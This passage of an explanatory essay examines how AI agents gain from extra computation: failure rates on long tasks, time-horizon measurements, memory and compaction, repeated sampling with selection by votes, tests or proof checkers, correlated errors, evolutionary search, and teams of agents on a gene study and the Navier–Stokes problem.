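Here s sets the scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that Hamilton found k values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced that agents' failure rates fall during a task, and that people's fall faster. So if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks.

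With k at 0.6, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is much closer to 27 minutes but still too high. A k of about 0.48 would give 27 minutes. Ord had expected this model's k to be closer to the human value, but Hamilton's fit gave it a k similar to those of the other agents. Ord says he is puzzled, and suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

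The choice of formula matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliable work, because it changes the estimated 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. For an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the estimate is about four minutes with a constant failure rate and about 15 seconds with a Weibull curve where k is 0.6. METR uses another curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon of today's agents.

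The curves may not even show that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be the easier ones, so failures will seem to become rarer with length. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the usual kinds can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however carefully anyone measures them.

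Zhao gets around the problem by checking whether an agent succeeds twice at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The matching task is more than twice as long if the rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, runs from separate batches suggested a rising rate.

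The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, though. In METR's newer data, only three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way showed a rising rate. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks whose lengths came from timing people, none of the ten strongest models did. The method also depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. And the apparent rise could just mean that a task taking a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao used AI tools for much of the mathematics and code, and reports checking the results personally.

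*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make decisions in working businesses, also concludes that the failure rate accelerates over long runs. It found that performance could collapse in as few as 16 steps when agents directed themselves. The best experiment, which Zhao recommends, would stop the same task at several lengths and repeat each version many times. Until somebody does this on a large scale, it won't be clear whether an agent that has worked well for ten hours is more likely or less likely to fail in the eleventh.

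### How long a task models can complete

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length by how long a human expert takes, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. On this set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A METR correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and said the figures it published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6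 Sol weren't robust either.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Ord notes that a program can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that their resource limits are generous. METR's researchers read through failed runs for their 2025 paper and found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes but still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to search for information.

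These measurements show that a model can complete about half of the tidy software tasks that take an expert a day or two, which no model could do in 2024. Sixteen hours is two working days, but a person can spend about 2,000 hours on a problem in a year. METR has too few long tasks to tell whether a single model can do more thinking than a person can.

### Memory

A model that keeps writing eventually fills its context window. A window of a million tokens holds about as much text as a person could read in 53 hours, which is enough for a long report and all of its sources but not for a year of work. Models have also had trouble using what is already in the window, though this has improved quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3% on a test of finding particular items in texts of 512,000 to one million tokens. But finding an item is easier than reasoning about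 everything in the text at once.

When the window fills up, an agent usually has to summarise its work so far. The software then removes most of the older text, and the model continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. After several rounds, the agent is working from summaries of summaries, and OpenAI says each one can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed. An agent that has lost that detail may try the same fix again.

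In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next. It can also search the earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. OpenAI introduced these abilities as an experimental feature, and its announcement gives no figures for how much they help.

The best evidence that memory matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules by playing. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it information about the game and carries out its moves. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past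 the first level with the official one.

Astra showed an even larger difference in absolute terms. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and used compaction, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, when both versions solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the one with better memory used 49% fewer tokens.

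TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the second harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored using the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Access to its earlier work therefore helped the model far more than thinking longer about each move. Some apparent limits on reasoning in long tasks may be failures to keep track of what has already happened, which developers can fix without a better model.

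ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other companies' models because those models use the same harness, while the higher score relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The games are also far shorter than a research project, and the important details are fairly easy to record. In a year of research, an agent would have to decide what to write down before it knew which details would matter.

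## Many attempts at once, and choosing among them

Another way to use more computation is to run a model many times on the same question and keep one of the answers. The attempts don't depend on each other, so a thousand can run at once in about the time the slowest one takes, and a bad start in one doesn't affect the rest. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.

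### Coverage

Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) is 63% with a hundred attempts and 99% with about 460.

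In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

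In these experiments, coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. On a single problem, the chance of at least one success would rise quickly and then level off. Coverage rises more slowly across a set of problems because they vary in difficulty, and ten times as many attempts let the model solve problems that are about ten times as hard for it.

For the same reason, putting a model's average success rate into the formula overestimates its coverage, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and never solves another. Its average success rate is 25%, which would give coverage of 94% after ten attempts. The true figure is 50%, because the model never solves the second problem.

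### Picking a correct attempt

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. What the user gets is:

success = coverage × chance of picking a correct attempt when there is one

Brown and colleagues found that the chance of picking a correct attempt can be low. They ran a small Llama model on 128 mathematics problems and chose among its answers by majority vote or with a reward model, which scores answers. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most raised final accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. By the formula above, the chance of picking a correct attempt when there was one fell from 49% to 42%, which cancelled most of the gain in coverage.

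*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why voting stops improving with more attempts. A problem counts toward coverage if any attempt is right, but voting solves it only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer, so it does worse than a single attempt. If the right answer still came up 30% of the time but no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the right answer would almost always win.

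A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score by nine points on the AIME but by less than one on GPQA Diamond. The answer formats may help explain the difference. GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong attempts can easily give the same answer. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tend to differ.

Voting therefore helps mostly with questions that a model already tends to get right. The rare correct attempts that raise coverage on hard problems will lose the vote. A checker good enough to recognise valid reasoning might still find them. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached the right answer to school mathematics problems and found that over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved.

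### Checks that make mistakes

A company can check each attempt separately and keep one that passes, instead of comparing attempts with each other. The results then depend heavily on how often the check passes a wrong answer.

Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the check passes all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and pass. Of the 9,900 wrong attempts, 99 also pass, so about half of what passes is wrong. A million attempts would give 10,000 correct passes and 9,900 wrong ones, which is the same proportion. If f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, then:

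share of passing attempts that are correct = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more can't raise the share. To make 99% of the passing attempts correct, the company would need a check that passes only about one in 10,000 wrong attempts. Harder problems need a better check. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the check still passes 1% of the wrong ones, about 99% of what passes is wrong. Running the same check again may not help, because a program with a bug that the tests don't cover will pass them every time.

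Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling matters in practice. They used two sets of simple programming tasks. Each task came with a few tests, and other researchers had already written much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with the original tests, then ran the thorough tests to see which programs worked. One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

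Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of them, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so they couldn't have caught up with GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also reports that less accurate models produce more false passes.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if computation is free but wrong answers do harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The models solved the easy tasks in their first few attempts, which left mostly hard ones, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. If mistakes do enough harm, it's best not to try at all. The best number varied a lot between models, though, and was much higher for some when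 mistakes did little harm.

These results also cast some doubt on the 56% that Brown and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Lite, because they used the same tests to select answers and to score them. The figure may include faulty programs that happened to pass.

A scoring model can have a similar problem. Hariri and colleagues cite studies in which picking the highest-scoring answer worked less well once there were too many to choose from. With more answers, the top score is more likely to go to one that the scoring model has overrated.

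### Program tests and proof checkers

The ceiling disappears if the check never passes a wrong answer. Proof checkers such as Lean come very close to this. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted, so it rejects even a convincing proof if there is a gap.

With such a check, any increase in coverage also increases the success rate. A model that proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts would have a 99% chance of producing a certified proof after about 460 attempts. A checker that sometimes rejects a correct proof, perhaps because it ran out of time, does less harm than one that accepts a wrong proof, because the model can usually try again. Brown and colleagues gave models 130 mathematics problems stated in Lean, and weaker models with many attempts solved more of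 them than GPT-4o did with one. But Lean only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so a person may still have to check that this statement matches the original question.

Program tests are weaker because they try only some of the possible inputs. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 competition problems on solutions that were supposed to be correct, and some of them failed on 35 of the problems. Some of the problems had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could give different results for the same program.

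Even so, people can often improve a set of tests. But many questions have no tests to run, so selection has to rely on a vote or another model's judgement.

### SELF-POT

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured coverage and selection separately on current models. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 in carrying out requests in everyday apps, and 30 at a computer's command line. They compared five cheaper models with Claude Opus 5.5, which made one attempt at each task. They fixed the set of tasks in advance and counted the cost of every model call, including calls that only judged other answers.

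Each of the cheaper models first made one attempt. On mathematics and programming, it then made two attempts and chose between them with a simple rule that used no further model calls. It also made three attempts, read them all and picked one. Two of the models also tried criticising and revising a single answer, which changed their mathematics and programming scores very little.

The simple rule for programming was to keep the program that got the most public examples right. These are the sample inputs and outputs that come with each problem. With two attempts, this rule raised the number of correct submissions from 419 to 450 out of 500, and no model lost a problem it had solved with one attempt. But three attempts with a judge gave only 376, fewer than a single attempt.

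Yang and colleagues then tried other ways of choosing among the programs from the three-attempt runs. The table shows how many of the 100 programming problems each model would have solved.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three correct | Judge chooses | Judge, or first program if the judge fails | Public examples choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
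| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 83 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 88 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 94 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 93 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Total (of 500) | 419 | 457 | 376 | 437 | 453 |

At least one attempt was correct in 457 of 500 cases (91%). Selecting an attempt with the judge led to a correct submission in 82% of those cases. Selecting with the public examples did so in 99% and cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

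Most of the judge's losses came from runs that ended without a valid choice, rather than from bad judgement. This happened in 64 of the 81 cases where a correct program was available and the model didn't submit it. In 359 cases every program was correct, but only 315 of these led to a correct submission. Submitting the first available program whenever the judge failed would have recovered 61 correct answers without extra computation. The fault is in the software around the model, and a developer could easily fix it. But elaborate systems carry this risk in general, because each added stage can fail and lose an answer that the model already had.

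Choosing by the public examples also worked better than using the judge. In the 98 cases where the model had produced both correct and incorrect programs, this method selected a correct one 94 times. The judge did so 61 times, or 78 with the first program as a fallback.

Mathematics has no public examples, and there the model judge did slightly better than the simple rule. On 292 sets of three answers, the judge with the same fallback picked a correct answer 186 times, and a majority vote did so 182 times. The difference could easily be chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. Without a reliable check, Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30, one fewer than with a single attempt, because it chose a wrong answer for the other eight.

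The app and command-line tasks don't allow this kind of selection, because an agent can't take back a message it has sent and try again. Instead, the models drafted several plans and carried out one. This didn't help on average, but it is weak evidence about planning. GPT-OSS failed at some stage in more than two thirds of the app tasks and MiniMax in all but one, often because they hadn't written a plan or choice in the required form. DeepSeek's model got through more of the tasks, and drafting two plans raised its score from 78 to 82 out of 160. Reviewing its own work every two steps lowered the score to 55.

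Extra attempts rarely made a cheap model a good replacement for Opus 5.5. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of 60 problems at about 10 cents each, while DeepSeek's model solved 52 with three attempts and a judge, at about 18 cents each. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek's model would cost about 9 cents per problem, less than Opus, but it would still be less accurate. On the app tasks, Opus scored 148 out of 160 and the best cheaper model scored 82. In programming, DeepSeek's model was a good replacement without extra attempts, solving 99 of 100 problems on the first try for about a cent each. Opus officially solved 93, but it would have solved 99 if the test system had included a common software library that six of its programs used.

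Yang and colleagues ran each test only once and designed some of the comparisons after seeing the results. They also used at most three attempts, so their findings are evidence about selection and don't show what thousands of attempts would do.

### Shared blind spots

More attempts can't help if p is zero. Brown and colleagues ran eight models from the Pythia family on competition programming problems, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect the models had seen too little code in training. A model has a tiny chance of writing almost any text, so p is rarely exactly zero. But 10,000 failures in a row suggest p is below about 0.03%, and it could be billions of times smaller.

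Ten thousand copies of a model have the same training and parameters, unlike ten thousand mathematicians, who have had different teachers and read different books. Every copy therefore starts with any gap or misconception the model has, and randomness in choosing tokens may not be enough to get any of them past it.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote among N attempts:

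effective number of votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the attempts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the attempts always fail together. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes and a million are worth only 3.3, because the number of independent votes can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. The study gave each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, to lower the correlation, but this didn't fix the problem.

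Using different models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same material were worth about two independent votes. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the developer made more difference, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but will have a larger proportion of those errors in common.

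*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Most of these studies used questions with only a few possible answers, so models could easily make the same mistake by chance. Errors in a long proof or program can differ in more ways. Using different models could also be valuable when there is a reliable way to check their answers. In the legal test, a perfect check would have raised the group's score to 98.4%.

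### Building on the best attempts

When attempts are independent, each one starts from the beginning, even if an earlier one got halfway to a solution. Evolutionary search instead keeps the best attempts and asks the model to improve them.

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the system runs each new version and scores it automatically. Cheng, Broadbent and Chappell (2025), in *Cognitive Loop via In-Situ Optimization*, describe how the system uses these scores to rank the programs and choose which to develop next, so the model doesn't have to guide the search alone.

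Keeping each improvement as it is found can enormously reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program needs ten separate improvements, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding all ten in a single attempt is 1 in 10²⁰. If the system keeps each improvement when it appears, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or about 1,000 in total.

This works only if each improvement raises the score. If the score stays at zero until all ten are in place, the system has no basis for choosing which attempts to keep. A flawed score is also more dangerous here than in a single round of selection, because a program that exploits the flaw becomes the starting point for later ones. The rounds also have to run one after another, so extra copies can make each round more productive but can't replace the sequence.

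When there are no useful scores along the way, the number of possibilities can grow far faster than any budget. If there are b options at each step, there are bᵈ ways to take d steps. A search that tries them all needs b times as much computation for each extra step, so k times the computation lets it look only this much further:

extra steps = log_b k

A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves. With a thousand times as much computation, an exhaustive search could look about two moves further ahead, and with a million times as much, about four.

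Random attempts have the same problem. If a model chooses correctly at each step half the time, it completes a 20-step solution in about one attempt in a million, and doubling the number of attempts only allows for one more step. If it chose correctly 90% of the time, about 12% of its attempts would succeed. Without that improvement in judgement, it would need more than 100,000 times as many attempts to produce the same number of correct solutions.

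Judgement can also help a search by ruling options out. If a system can reduce 30 options to the three most promising at each step, a thousand times as much computation lets it search about six steps further instead of two. Hariri and colleagues describe methods of this kind, in which the software scores unfinished answers and spends more computation on the promising ones. But a search may drop the right approach after a few steps because it looks bad at first, whereas independent attempts run to the end before they are judged. If the scoring model consistently underrates the right approach, a new search with more copies will probably drop it again.

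## Teams of agents that share their work

Agents in a team can learn from each other's dead ends and build on each other's progress, which independent copies can't do. Developers can give each agent a separate piece of the job and combine the results at the end, have every agent work on the whole job in a shared workspace, or put the agents in groups that message one another.

### Separate pieces combined at the end

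A job is easiest to divide when it already consists of separate parts. In *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (2026) used more than 7.7 million cells to measure how mouse brain cells respond to the loss of each of 1,947 genes linked to disease. Someone interpreting the results has to go gene by gene, checking which kinds of cell changed when the gene stopped working and searching the literature for a reason.

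In October 2026 OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the research institute Scripps Research gave this job to a team of agents. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the study, which used GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for the life sciences. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* that the team had nearly 2,000 agents, about one for each gene. Each agent studied how cells responded to the loss of its gene and looked for explanations in published papers. The researchers then combined the agents' reports into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, changes in cells, references and possible mechanisms. The run took 32 minutes.

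PerturbAI estimates that people working through the genes one at a time would need months to a year, but nobody timed people doing it. A working year of 2,000 hours would allow about an hour for each gene, and an agent had up to 32 minutes. So the estimate could hold even if an agent isn't much faster than a person. Nearly all the time saved could come from working on every gene at once, which 2,000 biologists could also do if someone could assemble them.

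The researchers also gave the same kind of work to a single agent. With the largest workload, it cited 11 scientific references while the team cited more than 700, according to *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* in Tom's Guide. The single agent presumably had to fit everything into one context window, whereas each member of the team had a whole window for one gene. The number of references measures how widely the agents searched, but a report with more references isn't necessarily more accurate.

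Biologists then compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the team, considering how novel the explanations were, how well the evidence supported them, and whether they deserved follow-up. They preferred the team's report in 75% of their judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, with ties in the other 8.3%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). Their preferences are better evidence than the reference count, but experts can prefer a report that turns out to be wrong. Two thousand agents also presumably did far more computation than one, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from dividing up the work and how much from doing more of it.

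The agents reproduced some known results and suggested new leads, which still need laboratory tests. One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare disease that can cause symptoms like those of Parkinson's. When DCTN1 stopped working, genes involved in making cholesterol became more active. The agents connected this with earlier findings that cells may make more cholesterol when they have trouble moving it internally. This raises the question of whether misplaced cholesterol contributes to the disease.

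Another lead concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to regulate cell growth. In some neurons of the cerebellum, losing Tsc2 changed the activity of several genes that neurons use to communicate, while losing Tsc1 had less effect. An agent that studies only one gene can't find a difference between two, so either somebody has to compare them when combining the reports or an agent has to look beyond its own piece. This is the main weakness of dividing a problem up. A set of 1,947 genes contains about 1.9 million possible pairs and 1.2 billion groups of three. If the important facts are about how genes act together, most of the work may remain after every agent has finished its piece.

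### A shared workspace

Many problems don't come in separate pieces. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which every agent worked on the whole problem. The agents were copies of one model with identical instructions, and none was in charge. Each had its own context window and private folder, but they shared a set of files, including a running log of messages.

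Each agent began by claiming a numbered slot and announcing an approach that no other agent had taken. When it made progress, it posted the result with enough evidence for the others to reproduce it. The agents also shared scores and failed ideas. Under their instructions, an agent could adopt a teammate's approach only if the results were clearly better, and even then it had to keep some variation of its own. Without that rule, the whole team could switch to the first idea that worked.

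The main test used the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Park and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that completes fewer than 1% of the games by itself, because stronger models now do too well alone for the games to show what a team adds. They ran a single agent 64 times on each of 25 games and teams of three and five agents 20 times each. A team completed a game if any member cleared every level.

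| Number of agents | Games completed by independent agents | Games completed by a team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

These results come from very few games. Teams of five completed only four of the 25 games in any run, and two of those four account for more than four fifths of their successes. On one of the two, LP85, a single agent failed all 64 times, while the team of five succeeded in 65% of its runs. Those 64 failures make a single-agent success rate above about 5% unlikely. Even at 5%, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 23% of the time.

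A single agent with more moves didn't do as well as the team either. On another game, SB26, the team of five finished in 15% of its runs, and five independent agents finished in about 8%. A single agent allowed five times the usual number of moves never finished.

Park and colleagues explain these gains by what they call verified progress sharing. Suppose a job has several stages, and the agents can tell when they have completed one. If they work independently, one of them has to get through every stage. In a team, everyone can move on as soon as anyone completes a stage. The time needed is therefore:

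independent agents = the shortest total time for any one agent

team = the shortest time for stage 1 + the shortest time for stage 2, and so on

Suppose one agent would take 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, and another would take 8 hours and 2. Either would need 10 hours alone, but together they need only 3 if each does the stage it is faster at.

The advantage of sharing grows with the number of stages. Suppose there are ten, and each takes an agent 10 hours on average, with a constant chance of finishing in any given hour. One agent has about a 3% chance of completing all ten in 50 hours. With five independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15%. A team of five that shares every success immediately has a better than 99.9% chance. Evolutionary search gets the same advantage from keeping each improvement, but here the agents decide what to keep.

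The calculation assumes that sharing takes no time and that the agents keep searching in different ways. If the five agents copy each other so closely that they are only as effective as two independent agents, each stage takes 5 hours on average instead of 2.

In one example, agents had to write a program that packs shapes made of joined squares into the smallest possible rectangle. Within three hours, the best of 20 three-agent teams that shared their work filled 94.5% of the area on average. The best of 60 single agents, which had the same total time, filled 88.3%, and the best published result was 89.4%.

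The winning team's first agent noticed that placing each piece as low as possible left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. It proposed choosing positions where a piece would touch as many filled squares as possible. Its version was slow, and the score barely changed for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every way of turning a piece. A third changed the rule to also count contact with the walls of the box. If the first agent had worked alone, its idea might have looked like a failure.

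These figures are for the best run of each kind, so they don't show how well a typical team did. Luck evidently mattered too. When Park and colleagues let teams of four using the same model work for up to 72 hours, the best result was 91.0%, lower than the three-hour record. They think this is because they ran only two such teams. Those teams still did better than the best of 12 single agents with the same time limit, which reached 89.1%.

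Another task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Over 96 hours, the best team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got down to 1,957 bytes, and the best of four independent agents got down to 3,160. Near the end, one agent on the team had a version 23 bytes larger than the team's best. The agent took the lead by combining its version with part of a teammate's design, which it could do only because it hadn't dropped its own approach.

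The program was also about a fifth smaller than the best human solution Park and colleagues knew of, which was 2,461 bytes. But they got that figure by converting an open-source model into their own format, so the model's author wasn't trying to win this contest.

Teams can do worse than agents working alone when tokens or moves are limited. In the puzzle games, teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, and independent agents did better until each had written about 400,000 tokens. When five agents had to share the moves usually given to one, they did worse than a single agent with all of those moves. With more tokens available, however, independent agents would need four to five times as many as the team to match its results.

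Teams also need to know whether they are making progress. The games show when a player clears a level, and the other two tasks return a score. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 jobs at a computer's command line, often gives less useful feedback. In one job, setting up a mailing list, the agents can run a check that people can subscribe, but the final test also covers whether messages arrive and whether people can unsubscribe.

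On these jobs, a single agent succeeded 52.5% of the time and a team of two 60.7%, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. The difference between the team and the independent agents is small, and the test included only two runs of the team. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because they reach 62.4% only if somebody can always pick the better of their two results. Park and colleagues are therefore right to treat this as weak evidence. But it fits earlier studies they cite, in which agents that debated a question without a reliable check gave in to a wrong majority or compromised between a good answer and a bad one.

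### Groups that message one another

Five agents can keep up with one shared log, but 10,000 would fill it far faster than any of them could read it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in which the company divided its agents into groups of different sizes. The agents could message others in their group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet.

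The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, treating it as a continuous substance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this by smoothing out the motion. OpenAI says that its agents proved a singularity can occur. Their example is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. The example includes a smooth outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

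OpenAI started the run on 1 September 2026 with agents working on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Separate groups worked on easier problems, including a version of the question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler version, for a fluid with no outside force, in about 50 hours.

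The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used the programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. One of the groups given these prompts found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

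Smithsonian described the agents as working largely autonomously. That is fair for the mathematics, since the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. But people chose the problem, moved the agents and decided when to spread ideas between groups. A research director makes those kinds of decisions, and the run didn't test how well the agents would have made them.

In the course of solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Taking the number of agents as 10,000 throughout:

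130 billion tokens ÷ 10,000 agents = 13 million tokens per agent

13 million tokens ÷ (88 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens per second

130 billion tokens ÷ 38 million tokens per working year ≈ 3,400 working years of reading

The rate is a rough average, because many agents joined partway through. It is about eight times as fast as a person reads, slightly below the range Amodei suggested. The total is more than any person could read. It would amount to less than a 40-year career of reading only if it took more than 85 of the agents' tokens to match one token of human reading. That isn't impossible, because thousands of agents working on one problem must have repeated a lot of what others had already written.

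The agents spent most of their effort on their own work. On average, each sent a message about every 20 minutes and wrote 48,000 tokens per message sent. They also can't all have followed the whole discussion. Even if messages averaged only 50 tokens, they would total 135 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window of a million. Few agents could have known what most of the others had found, which may be why the staff had to collect ideas and pass them between groups.

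After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it, leaving mathematicians to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. Smithsonian wrote that a solution "may have finally come to light", and TechSpot wrote that outside mathematicians would now review the paper. The Clay Institute's rules require a published solution to stand for two years before it can win the prize, so a formal decision couldn't come before late 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money.

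Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had already solved the Euler problem for a fluid with an outside force. Some people suspected that OpenAI's models had benefited from data about their unpublished work. OpenAI acknowledges that the two solved that problem first and denies seeing their work before it was released, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

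### Training models to work together

Before 2026, researchers had little success in getting agents to cooperate. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said in June 2025 that AI systems were like cavemen, because each worked alone, with no civilisation to draw on. He later explained why teams were so hard to train, in comments collected by the newsletter Understanding AI. Developers had taught reasoning models to think alone, and he said that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He also thought that researchers had relied on methods that needed too much human guidance and wouldn't work at a larger scale.

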